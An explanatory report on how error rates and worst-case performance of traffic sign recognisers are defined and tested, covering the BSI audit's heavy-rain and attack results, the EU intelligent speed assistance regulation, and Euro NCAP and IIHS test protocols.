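# Allowed worst-case error rates and performance indicators for traffic sign recognition in driver assistance

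## What does a traffic sign recogniser do, and what can "worst case" mean for it?

A traffic sign recogniser is the software in a car, usually a neural network, that finds and identifies signs in camera images. Carmakers use it for driver assistance, meaning functions that inform or warn the driver, or control part of the driving, while the human remains responsible. Its main use is intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when the car exceeds it. Every recogniser misreads some signs, so somebody has to decide how many errors are acceptable. They can also set an allowed worst-case error, which is the highest error rate that a requirement permits under a named adverse condition, such as heavy rain. But people use "worst case" for at least four different things, and a recogniser can do well on one and badly on another.

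### From the camera to the dashboard

Suppose a car is approaching a 50 km/h sign. From 200 m away, the sign may fill as little as 10 × 10 pixels of the camera image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). The software first performs detection, searching the image and drawing a box around anything that looks like a sign. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) describes a design in which one detector looks for vehicles, pedestrians and signs, and passes the contents of each sign's box to a separate classifier.

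The classifier assigns a probability to each sign type in its training data and outputs the most probable type as its reading. Many research classifiers are trained on the 43 types in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of sign images that Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) presented in *Man vs. Computer*. If a sign's type was not in the training data, the classifier still gives it one of the labels it was trained on, unless the designers have added an "unknown" option.

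The camera films the same sign many times as the car drives up to it. In the recordings behind GTSRB, one pass produced between 5 and 250 images, with the early ones tiny and the late ones prone to motion blur. A tracker therefore links the boxes from successive frames to one physical sign, so that the software can combine its readings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes one way to do this on a small on-board computer. The system keeps the last five readings of each sign and outputs the most frequent. Once a label has come up often enough, and with enough confidence, the system locks it, and only a label that is frequent and has clearly higher confidence can then replace it. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over reading each frame separately. However, adding the same tracking, voting and filtering steps to a different recogniser lowered its accuracy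 from 72.90% to 66.98%.

A recogniser can read a speed limit sign correctly and still give the wrong limit for the car, because the sign may apply to another road. Lazar and colleagues' system for automated driving checks this in stages. It compares the sign's position with the lane geometry in a map, sets aside signs more than 100 m away (about 3.3 seconds of driving at 108 km/h), and discards signs seen from behind. A final classifier then decides whether a sign, such as a speed limit for one lane, applies to the car's path.

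Cars also use maps as a second source for the speed limit. According to Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates car safety, the BMW i5 combines map limits with camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs. Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues explain in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) that a stored map cannot contain roadworks limits or the changing limits on electronic signs, while a camera will miss a sign behind a truck.

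The camera and the map can also be wrong together. Bargeton and colleagues encountered this case on the road. A car takes an exit lane with a limit of 50 km/h, but the map software still places it on the main road, where the limit is 80. At the same moment, the camera picks up an 80 sign to the left, meant for the main road. Both sources give 80, so weighing one against the other cannot help. Bargeton and colleagues used the camera to detect lane changes and added a rule that the system accepts only limits lower than the current one on an exit lane.

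### Showing a limit and acting on it

In the simplest systems, the result only appears on the dashboard. The *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist operation* page of Kia's owner's manual describes a display that shows the limit, blinks red when the driver exceeds it, and shows three dashes when the system cannot recognise a limit. If the limit changes while cruise control is on, an arrow prompts the driver to adjust the set speed. A wrong number can mislead a driver who did not see the sign, but the car does nothing until the driver acts.

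Cruise control can also take over that last step. Kia's *Auto set speed change (if equipped with the navigation)* explains that, on roads with limits above 70 km/h, if the driver's set speed equals the current limit, it automatically follows later limits. A misreading then changes the car's speed, and the driver has to notice and correct it. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) reports a warning from the British testing organisation Thatcham Research that implausible limits can cause harsh braking or acceleration when adaptive cruise control uses them.

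The same recogniser with the same error rate therefore poses a different risk in each arrangement. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider a system that only displays signs to have low safety relevance, but they think it might fall under ASIL A if its output helps to regulate the car's speed. ASIL (automotive safety integrity level) is the risk grade in ISO 26262. It runs from A (lowest) to D (highest) and depends on how severe, frequent and controllable a hazard is.

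Errors can also arise after classification. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km with Tesla's FSD, a driver assistance feature that performs most driving tasks under the driver's supervision. The screen showed that the system had recognised 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). A three-day test by an advocacy group is weak evidence about how often the fault occurs, but it shows that the accuracy of the displayed limit can differ from that of the classifier.

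### Kinds of error and what to count

A recogniser can miss a sign, mistake it for a different sign, report a sign where there is none, or correctly read a sign that applies to another road or lane. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists causes for all of these errors: rain, snow, fog, sun glare, numbers on other signs that the system mistakes for a speed limit, a sign attached to another vehicle, and a sign standing between the main road and an exit. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), points out that people can also cause errors deliberately, for example by projecting a traffic sign onto a building.

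A driver may be unable to tell a missed sign from a misread one. If the car misses the 30 sign at the edge of a village and the map does not supply the new limit, the display still shows the old limit of 50, as it would if the car had misread the 30 as a 50.

In *Modular Traffic Signs Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection*, Moutarde, Bargeton and colleagues (2009) tested their early speed limit system on about 150 minutes of French daytime video containing 281 speed limit signs. It read 250 correctly (89%), missed 29 (10.3%) and misread 2 (0.7%). It also raised no false alarms. A false alarm has no real sign behind it, so its rate should be given per hour or per kilometre, not as a share of signs. Even so, a rate is hard to estimate from these 150 minutes, because Moutarde and colleagues had picked the footage around moments when speed limit signs were in view. The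 system might have raised false alarms on long stretches with nothing but advertising boards.

Some measures leave out whole kinds of error. Lazar and colleagues report an object miss ratio of 0.49%, which they define as

$$\text{object miss ratio} = \frac{\text{signs missed}}{\text{signs found} + \text{signs missed}}$$

The ratio covers detection only. A 30 that the system finds and then reads as an 80 does not raise it.

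The choice between counting images and counting signs matters just as much. GTSRB contains 51,840 images but only a little over 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each. The best network in the original competition read 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly and made about 68 errors. Stallkamp and colleagues found that more than 15% of these errors came from a single sign, which the camera had overexposed and the network misread in half of its images. Counting by sign would turn those errors into at most one failure, or none if a vote over the sign's images gave the right answer.

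The driver's experience also depends on time and distance. Distance-based accuracy is the share of the distance driven during which the car holds the correct limit, while event-based accuracy is the share of limit changes at which it shows the correct new one. A car that gets a long motorway stretch right but several short village limits wrong will score well on distance-based accuracy and poorly on event-based accuracy. Mishra and colleagues add the flip rate, which measures unsteadiness by how often the label changes between consecutive observations of the same sign. They warn that a system that always gives the same wrong label has a perfect flip rate of zero.

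Any of these can serve as a key performance indicator (KPI), a measurement with a target value for judging whether a system performs well enough. Euro NCAP (2024), for example, drafted a target of more than 80% for both distance-based and event-based accuracy. A KPI also needs an operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds the function is designed for. A score from dry daytime roads is little use for a function that drivers will also use at night in the rain.

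### Four meanings of "worst case"

The usual headline figure is average accuracy, the share of all test signs read correctly, with conditions and sign types pooled. Let the test set hold $N$ signs, with one image each to keep things simple. Write $x_i$ for the image of sign $i$, $y_i$ for its true type and $f(x_i)$ for the recogniser's reading. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Then

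$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

"Worst case" can mean the worst condition. The tester sorts the signs by named conditions, such as clear, heavy rain or night, computes accuracy within each group and takes the lowest value. With $N_c$ signs in condition $c$:

$$A_{\text{condition}} = \min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\,\text{in}\,c} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

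It can mean the worst sign class. The arithmetic is the same, but the groups are now sign types $k$, with $N_k$ signs each:

$$A_{\text{class}} = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Researchers often report the mean of the class accuracies, with every class weighted equally. In one image test by Mishra and colleagues, a recogniser labelled 83.89% of all signs correctly, but its class-averaged accuracy was only 58.13% because it did much worse on the rarer sign types. Even the class average doesn't show how low the accuracy was on the worst type.

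In security research, "worst case" usually means the worst input. Here the tester allows somebody to alter each image, within a set limit $\varepsilon$, in whatever way does the most damage. The limit might be a maximum change in the brightness of any pixel. Writing $\delta$ for the alteration and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ for its size:

$$A_{\text{input}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

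The minimum is now inside the sum, so a sign counts as correct only if the recogniser reads it correctly under every permitted alteration. In practice, testers search for harmful alterations and may miss some, so the score they measure can be too high. The score is also meaningless without the limit on the size of the alterations, because a large enough alteration can turn any sign into any other.

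None of the three scores can exceed average accuracy, but their order relative to each other can vary. The table gives hypothetical results for one recogniser tested on 10,000 signs.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Signs tested | Read correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| Worst-condition accuracy (heavy rain) | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Worst-class accuracy ("end of all limits") | 100 | 70 | 70% |
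| Worst-input accuracy (small pixel changes) | 10,000 | 3,500 | 35% |

Errors in heavy rain barely lower average accuracy because few of the test signs were in heavy rain. If accuracy in heavy rain fell from 80% to 60%, average accuracy would fall only from 98% to 97%.

Worst-condition and worst-class accuracy are still averages, though over smaller groups of signs, so they put no bound on any single reading. A recogniser that scores 80% in heavy rain may have a lower chance of reading a particular sign correctly in those conditions. If 10 of the 100 "end of all limits" signs stood in heavy rain and the recogniser read 2 of them correctly, its accuracy on those 10 would be 20%. That is far below its scores for heavy rain and for that sign class, and it can't be seen from either score. Finer groups would expose this gap, but each would contain fewer signs and its score would still be an average.

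These formulas do not measure the fourth meaning, the worst consequence, because they weight every misreading equally, as the GTSRB competition did. For the driver, a 100 shown as an 80 is a nuisance, while a 30 shown as an 80 could end in a crash if cruise control acts on it. BSI illustrates an attack with a more drastic error, in which the software takes a stop sign for a 100 km/h limit. Such an error may be very rare, and may occur in good weather on a common sign type. Suppose that 190 of the 200 errors behind the table's first row set the limit too low and 10 set it far too high. If a second recogniser misread the same 200 signs with those numbers reversed, every score in the table could stay the same.

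## How did an audit specify the allowed worst-case error?

In 2022, a German project turned two of these meanings, the worst condition and the worst input, into a test that a recogniser could pass or fail. BSI commissioned the project, AIMobilityAuditPrep, and worked on it with the car parts supplier ZF and the IT security testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. Alagarswamy and colleagues, who came from all three organisations, published the audit in 2023. They built the recogniser to try out their requirements, and the results do not describe any product on the road.

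### Where the 50 requirements came from

An audit compares a system with a standard, and the standards for cars contained little about neural networks. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. A recogniser that misreads a sign in the rain has usually not malfunctioned in this sense, because the camera, chip and software may all be working as built. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) lists a second standard, ISO 21448, for the shortcomings of a function that works as intended. Alagarswamy and colleagues found no specific guidelines for AI in either standard, or in security rules such as UN Regulation 155.

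They therefore took the parts of existing standards that were relevant to AI, adapted them and added their own requirements. This produced 50 requirements, which BSI published in full in its project report, *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation throughout a system's life. Some apply only to the AI component, while others apply to the entire system in the car.

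Requirement 7, in the second group, reads, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." Von Twickel traces it to several test methods in ISO 26262. One is fault injection, in which testers introduce a fault and observe how the system responds. Others are stress tests, tests of resistance to interference, tests based on field experience, and "error guessing", in which testers use their judgement to predict where a system will fail. Alagarswamy and colleagues extended the idea to bad weather, poor lighting and attacks.

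They also adopted ISO 26262's system for grading how strongly a method is recommended at each ASIL. "Highly recommended" means that a system at that risk level needs the method. Requirement 7 is highly recommended at all four levels, A to D. This makes sense for such a general demand, but the grade is therefore the same for a dashboard display and an emergency brake. Any stricter test for the riskier function has to come from the numbers that the auditor fills in.

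Alagarswamy and colleagues also rate how hard each requirement is to use. They rate the testability of Requirement 7 as high, because the verdict follows from a measurement, but its application as complex and the effort of making it concrete as "major". An auditor must choose a performance measure, an adverse condition and a limit for each use. Requirement 30, that the training and test data be independent, takes only minor effort because it has no parameters to set.

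### Why the auditors chose traffic signs

Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten uses of AI in cars, including collision avoidance, lane keeping, driver monitoring and route planning. They rated each on its relevance to safety, its complexity, how easily somebody could attack its AI component, the resources needed to build an example, and how well the results would apply to other uses.

They dropped route planning, driver monitoring and the prediction of other road users' behaviour because they thought direct attacks on the AI in these uses were unrealistic. Collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation dropped out because they typically need larger models and have fewer public datasets. Three candidates remained, with these ratings from Alagarswamy and colleagues:

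| Use | Relevance to safety | Complexity | Ease of attack | Resources needed | Carries over to other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | High | Medium | Simple | Medium | Medium |
| Traffic sign assistant | Low | Simple | Simple | Low | Medium |
| Road user detection | High | Complex | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The auditors chose the traffic sign assistant because it was the cheapest of the three systems to test, which let them try out more requirements. It was also the least relevant to safety, since it only displays signs. An error rate that is tolerable for it may be far too high for a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the signs.

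### Parameters, procedure and verdict

For every requirement, the auditor selects and justifies the parameters, then describes the test procedure and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

For Requirement 7, Alagarswamy and colleagues chose accuracy as the performance measure and heavy rain as the worst case, and required an accuracy above 90%. They chose heavy rain because the car would drive in Germany, where it is common, and reasoned that the assistant would still be reliable enough at 90% accuracy.

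The procedure requires images of every sign type in heavy rain, none of which were used to train the network. The auditor can collect photographs taken in heavy rain or add artificial rain to clear ones. Alagarswamy and colleagues added it with Albumentations, a software library for altering images, and included this step in a toolbox that other auditors can extend.

The tested network was a ResNet-18, a common baseline for image recognition. Alagarswamy and colleagues trained it on the GTSRB training images without augmentation, meaning they added no altered copies of the images, such as copies with artificial rain or blur. Von Twickel gives the network's accuracy under standard conditions as above 99%.

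They then repeated the audit with an attack in place of the rain. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works out how each pixel would have to change to push the network towards a wrong answer. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process, while keeping the total alteration within a set budget. Von Twickel reports the exact counts for both tests:

| Worst case | Images | Read correctly | Misread | Accuracy | Verdict (limit: above 90%) |
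|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heavy rain | 2,580 | 2,031 | 549 | 78.72% | Fail |
| PGD attack | 2,580 | 552 | 2,028 | 21.40% | Fail |

The rain result is so far below the limit that chance in the choice of images is unlikely to explain the fail. The network misread about 21 in 100 images in simulated rain and fewer than 1 in 100 without it. An auditor who looked only at average accuracy would have had no reason to object to the network.

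The same network passed the two other requirements that Alagarswamy and colleagues describe. The datasets were separate, which met Requirement 30. For Requirement 33, which is to explain the network's decisions, the researchers used GradCAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the decision. The coloured areas lay in the centre of the images, where the sign is. Only the worst-case test revealed a fault, the network's failure in rain.

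### Weaknesses in the specification

Requirement 7 is loosely worded. In a fault injection test, an error is something the tester does to the system, but in Requirement 7 it is something the system may do, up to a limit. Alagarswamy and colleagues use "worst-case error" in both senses. They call heavy rain an example of one, and they set the "allowed worst-case error" as an accuracy greater than 90%. Taken literally, that makes the allowed error a minimum score, though it is clear enough that they mean an error rate below 10% in heavy rain. A regulation or a supplier's contract would need to state the limit as an error rate and specify which kinds of error count towards it.

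A larger problem is that the limit applies to an average. With 2,580 images, an accuracy above 90% allows up to 257 misreadings, regardless of which signs they affect. Alagarswamy and colleagues used 60 images of each sign type for the explanation test. The rain test probably did too, since 60 images of 43 types make 2,580. In that case, a network could misread every image of the 30, 50, 80 and 100 km/h signs (240 errors) and still pass. Equal numbers per type would also mean that the 79% gives an "end of all limits" sign the same weight as a 50 km/h sign, as if both were equally common on the road.

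The audit also tests only one kind of weather, heavy rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues justify this by saying that heavy rain is common in Germany. That is a good reason to include it, but fog, snow or low sun might be harder for the same network, so a test of worst-condition accuracy would have to cover them too.

The first step of the procedure requires a justification for the 90%, but Alagarswamy and colleagues only asserted that it is sufficient. They did not connect it to how often drivers meet signs in heavy rain, how often drivers would notice a wrong reading, or what would happen if they did not. They used the same 90% for the attack, although an attack is much rarer than rain and the attacker may be trying to cause a crash. They also selected their requirements for ASIL A with automatic speed control in mind, but defended the 90% as reliable enough for an assistance system.

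The severity of the adverse condition matters as much as the limit. The network scored above 99% with no rain and 79% with the simulated heavy rain, so in some lighter rain it would presumably have scored just over 90% and passed. "Heavy rain" in the audit means whatever the software's settings produced, and Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to judge whether the strength and structure of the drops are realistic. Real rain can also leave water on the windscreen, cause spray from other cars and make the road dark and reflective, so the simulation could be too harsh or too lenient.

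Simulated rain also makes the test easy to game. A developer who knows which software the auditor uses could add the same artificial rain to the training images. The score would probably rise, since the audited network had trained without such images, but the auditor would find it hard to tell whether the recogniser had become better in real rain or only at ignoring that particular pattern of streaks. The auditor could guard against this by testing on real rain photographs that the developer has never seen.

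The description of the attack is also incomplete, because Alagarswamy and colleagues give its budget as 0.3 but do not say how they measure it. If 0.3 is the most that any pixel may change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the attack can turn a medium grey into a dark or light grey, and a person would easily see the difference. If 0.3 limits the combined change over all pixels, the alteration could be almost invisible. Two auditors who read the number differently could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same network. PGD also alters the image digitally, after the camera has taken it, whereas Alagarswamy and colleagues say that physical attacks, carried out in the environment, are a larger threat and more important to test.

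Requirement 7 is meant for the entire system, but the audit applied it only to the classifier. The test images were already cropped to the sign, so the audit did not count signs that a detector would miss, for example because of rain. Suppose that in heavy rain a detector finds 92% of signs and the classifier reads 95% of those correctly. Each part is above 90%, but together they get only 87% of the signs right. The classifier's results could also understate the system's accuracy, because a system that combines several frames or uses a map could correct some of the classifier's misreadings.

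### How far the weaknesses count against the audit

Alagarswamy and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They say that the 90% and the heavy rain are only an example of how to test the requirement, and that a real audit would need a rationale from domain experts. They add that the required accuracy might have to change with the operating domain, the level of automation and any measures that limit the damage of an error. Their next steps are to audit a more complete system than a lone classifier, use real hardware and test tracks, and apply the requirements to industrial products.

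The audit met that aim. It filled in three parameters of a sentence too general to test and produced a verdict that another team could check. It also showed that a network with more than 99% accuracy can fail badly once a requirement specifies a condition. But citing 90% as the accuracy that BSI or anyone else considers acceptable in heavy rain would be a mistake.

The reply does not cover everything, because even if experts replaced the 90% with a well-founded number, the requirement would bound only an average and errors could still be concentrated on a few sign types. Better wording alone can fix some of this. For example, the requirement could read, "In heavy rain, the car shall display a wrong speed limit after no more than 10% of the signs it passes, for each speed limit separately." The 10% is still arbitrary, but this version states an error rate, counts signs instead of images, covers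 the whole system and stops a good score on one sign from hiding a bad score on another. It would also cost more to test, since every speed limit would need enough signs of its own in heavy rain.

### The follow-up project and the 2025 guideline

BSI had planned from the start to go beyond one demonstration. eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* quotes Silke Bargstädt-Franke, a head of department at BSI, saying "testing standards cannot be developed on paper". The first project was to prepare the requirements, methods and tools, and a second was to try them on two specific uses.

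The same three organisations worked on that second project, AIMobilityAudit. B2B Cyber Security, a trade news site, reported that the project would develop concrete test criteria and recommendations for vehicle safety testing, and that ZF's AI laboratory would carry it out by September 2024. In June 2023, during the project, Von Twickel, who managed the work at BSI, said the partners wanted to examine more complex systems and other requirements, apply the requirements to industry-grade systems and test how well current defences work. They also planned a technical guideline for homologation, the process by which authorities approve a type of vehicle for sale.

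In January 2025, BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, which met in Geneva from 20 to 24 January. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the two documents, GRVA-21-27 and GRVA-21-28, under the agenda item on AI in vehicles. As its title indicates, the guideline covers how to derive requirements and evaluate them in practice, which the 2023 audit had left to domain experts when it picked 90% as an example.

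GRVA reports to WP.29, the UN forum where governments agree on common vehicle regulations. In March 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom asked WP.29 to set up a separate group on AI. Their proposal, UNECE's *AI* (2025), gives much the same reason as the one that led to the 50 requirements. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and the approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how such features are developed. WP.29 agreed to set up the group, whose tasks included reviewing existing standards and producing a guidance document on best practice. The EU's representative insisted that the result should not prejudge whether binding rules were needed.

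Germany gave the new group a guidance document on AI in the automotive sector in December 2025. In May 2026, Germany and Japan followed it with UNECE's *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026), which builds partly on the German guidance and recommends a sequence of steps similar to the BSI audit. A manufacturer would classify the risk, derive general and AI-specific requirements, define test criteria and thresholds, and evaluate the system repeatedly over the vehicle's lifetime. It would also look for risks that existing standards do not cover and match the strictness of its safety measures to the risk. The manufacturer would thus define the thresholds for each system, as with the parameters in Requirement 7.

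The group has not settled how much of this to adopt. Its main product so far is UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes risks at each stage of an AI system's life and illustrates ways to manage them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues the group's papers, an early version listed lack of robustness and insufficient test coverage among the risks. Both apply to a sign recogniser trained and tested mainly in clear weather. France wanted to keep two further risks in the text: attackers manipulating inputs, and unreliable estimates of a system's own uncertainty. AAPC also submitted comments, seeking neutral language that would not pre-empt regulatory requirements, and the United States marked passages it considered outside the group's remit.

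In June 2026, UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* described the reference document as unfinished and included the group's request for more time. The group received another year, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and must now prepare a formal document for WP.29's June 2027 session. At WP.29's March session, Sweden's representative had pointed out that, in the longer term, somebody must clarify how approval authorities and their technical services should assess the use of AI.

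## What error rates do EU law and consumer ratings allow, and what do cars achieve?

Carmakers who sell in the EU must meet a 90% rule for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), whereas the 90% accuracy in the BSI audit was only an example. The European Commission set the rule in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022. Every newly registered car in the EU has had to have ISA since July 2024, according to the FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026).

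The two figures have little in common because the auditors counted images in simulated heavy rain, while the regulation's figure is based on kilometres and excludes heavy rain.

### Error limits in the regulation

The regulation restricts errors in determining the speed limit in two ways, one for individual signs and one for a whole drive.

The car must recognise every speed limit sign that shows a number and determine the limit no later than 2.0 seconds after passing it. In that time a car travels 28 m at 50 km/h and 72 m at 130 km/h. The same deadline applies to implicit signs, which change the limit without showing a new number, such as a motorway sign or a crossed-out 70. Taken literally, this rule allows no errors when the sign and the conditions fit the regulation's description.

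The regulation sets minimums for distance-based accuracy, the share of the distance driven with the correct limit. The minimum is 90% for the whole drive and 80% on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar fast roads.

Suppose a 100 km route includes 30 km of urban roads, and the car has the wrong limit for 6 of those urban kilometres. Its urban accuracy is 24/30, or 80%, and its total accuracy is 94%, so it meets the minimums of 80% and 90% and passes. If each urban speed zone is 500 m long, the car has got 12 of 60 zones wrong. All 12 could be 30 km/h zones outside schools, because the distance rule sets no minimum for each speed limit. Without the 80% urban minimum, all 10 km of error that the 90% rule allows could be urban, and the car could pass with an urban accuracy of 67%.

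The manufacturer must ensure that the car meets these percentages for at least 14 years after it was built. If the system relies on a map, the manufacturer must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. However, the European Commission lists the failure warning light and the integrity of the software as the features to check in periodic roadworthiness inspections. Inspectors do not repeat the road test, so a ten-year-old car with a scratched windscreen and an old map could fall below 90% without anyone measuring it.

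The EU's AI Act does not add a stricter limit. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article does not apply directly to cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules. The Commission must instead take such requirements into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules.

### How the approval test works

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car, a technical service (a testing organisation that works for the approval authority) checks the ISA system in three tests.

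In the test of numbered signs, the technical service chooses at least three different signs, including electronic ones, and puts them where the car's map does not show them, so the car must read them with its camera or receive the limit from other vehicles. The driver passes each sign in the middle of the lane, with a clear view of it for at least one second and no other sign in view. The car must display every limit correctly within the 2.0 seconds. For the other numbered signs in the EU's catalogue, the manufacturer only has to provide documents. A car that misread one numbered sign in ten would still have a 73% chance of reading three signs correctly ($0.9^3$), so a pass is weak evidence that the car recognises all signs.

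The technical service also tests at least three implicit signs. It can combine this test with the third test, a drive on public roads, in which case the distance-based result serves as the evidence.

The road test covers 400 km in a single loop. Each of the three road types must make up at least 25% of it, and at least 15% must be in darkness. The technical service and the manufacturer can agree to stop after 300 km if the score has stayed within ±5% over the last 50 km. The technical service may accept the manufacturer's data for parts of the test.

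The darkness requirement does not ensure that a car is accurate at night, because there is no separate minimum for night accuracy. A car may have the wrong speed limit for 40 of the 400 km. If 60 km are in darkness and all 40 wrong kilometres fall there, the car's accuracy at night is only 33%, but it still passes if the errors are spread over the three road types.

The manufacturer, the technical service and the authority agree on an outline of the route beforehand. The car should pass or fail because of its technical performance and not "by virtue of an extreme route choice". This protects the manufacturer from a route full of unusual junctions and the public from one entirely on empty motorway. But a manufacturer that knows the route could correct its map data there before the test, and the car would then score better than on other roads. For the rest of the EU, the manufacturer has to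 identify difficult situations in the member states, show how the car handles them and assess its map data. The technical service judges this from documents.

### Driving that the rules leave out

The European Commission's limits apply only to signs with the design, size and position that national standards prescribe. The signs must also have no significant damage, such as fading, bending or vandalism, and no leaves, snow or dirt covering any part of them. The limits do not apply in direct blinding sunlight, or when fog, heavy rain or snow makes signs harder to see.

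These exclusions are reasonable, since a technical service cannot schedule fog, two cars' scores are hard to compare if only one drove through a storm, and drivers cannot read a snow-covered sign either. But drivers can often still read signs in heavy rain, the condition in which the audited network's accuracy fell to 79%. Because EU law excludes heavy rain, it defines no allowed worst-case error for it, and a car could get every speed limit wrong in such weather without breaking the 90% rule.

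The system may also ignore limits that depend on special circumstances, such as the weather, the time of day or a trailer, if it cannot take them into account. It must then assume the most common case. On French motorways, for example, the limit is normally 130 km/h but 110 km/h in rain. If a car shows 130 km/h there in light rain, the test counts those kilometres as correct even though the legal limit is 110 km/h.

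Beyond the test, point 2.2 of the regulation's technical annex requires the system to be "designed to avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", which would include rain and dirty signs. This requirement has no numerical limit and no test procedure of its own. An authority might use it against a manufacturer that ignored an obvious weakness, but would struggle to say which error rate was too high.

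Two other rules apply when a car cannot determine the speed limit. If something blocks the camera for more than a moment, the car must display a failure warning. In certain other cases where no limit is available, the display must make this clear and put a question mark next to any assumed limit it shows.

### Euro NCAP's targets and the American draft

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, and a car that misses a target loses points but stays on sale. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024) had draft targets of more than 80% by distance and by event, and the March 2025 version kept them. In the October 2025 version, Euro NCAP changed the event-based target to "> 80 -10%". The current version, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) from July, repeats this without explanation. It probably means a margin of 10 percentage points, so that a car needs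 more than 70%. If so, a car can get almost three in ten events wrong and still get full points for this measure.

For event-based accuracy, the July 2026 version defines an event as any change in the legal limit or in the displayed limit. If a car reads an 80 sticker on a lorry as a new limit, the false change therefore counts as an event, even though the legal limit has stayed the same. Rightly ignoring a sign that applies only in snow or to other kinds of vehicle also counts as a correct event. The display has to change within 2 seconds before or after the legal limit does, or within 10 m at very low speeds. The calculation includes only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims its system can handle, whereas distance-based accuracy covers all limits.

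The test laboratory measures both on a route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. Euro NCAP's older procedure used a 60-mile (97 km) drive and a test track, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Euro NCAP's *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026) describes the equipment for the new drive. One camera films the road, another films the dashboard and two film the lane markings, while a satellite receiver and a laser scanner record the car's position and surroundings. Analysts can then compare each sign with what the car displayed at that moment.

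Between 5% and 10% of the route in each country is urban, and at least 60% is motorway. A car that showed the wrong limit on every urban kilometre could therefore still score 90% by distance, above the 80% target. Unlike the EU, Euro NCAP sets no minimum for each road type. The event-based target partly makes up for this, because limits usually change more often in towns.

The same car could still score lower on Euro NCAP's route than in the EU approval test, so Euro NCAP's 80% is not simply a weaker version of the EU's 90%. Euro NCAP counts limits that depend on rain or the time of day, which the EU lets a car ignore, and its accuracy rules don't exclude bad weather or damaged signs.

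Accuracy has a modest influence on the rating. Each of the two accuracy targets is worth 2 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance. A cruise control that adopts the speed limits, with or without the driver's confirmation, is worth 8 points, and the speed assistance rules set no minimum accuracy for earning these points. Manufacturers therefore gain more points from connecting the recogniser to the car's speed than from making it accurate, although this connection makes errors more dangerous.

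Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades assisted driving separately. It carries over the speed assistance score and adds 5 points for reacting to new limits in time. For a lower limit, the car must start slowing down before its front axle passes the sign, which is much stricter than the EU's deadline of 2 seconds after the sign.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is preparing its own rating. Its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (June 2026) describes tests on a closed track in daylight, without rain, snow or fog. If the car drives towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. The driver passes a sign with a higher limit and then one with a lower limit, and testers check whether the car displays both limits. To test the warnings, the driver also passes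 25 and 45 mph signs at various speeds above the limit. The draft sets no required accuracy, and IIHS will decide on the scoring after a first round of tests. Because the procedure uses only a few clean signs on a straight track, it can show whether a car has a working system but can hardly measure how often that system fails on the road.

| | EU regulation | Euro NCAP (July 2026) | IIHS draft (June 2026) |
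|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failing | No approval | Loss of points | Not yet decided |
| Accuracy by distance | At least 90%, and 80% per road type | More than 80% | None |
| Accuracy by sign or event | Every numbered test sign (at least 3) | "> 80 -10%" | No percentage |
| Location | 400 km on public roads | At least 2,000 km on public roads | Closed track |
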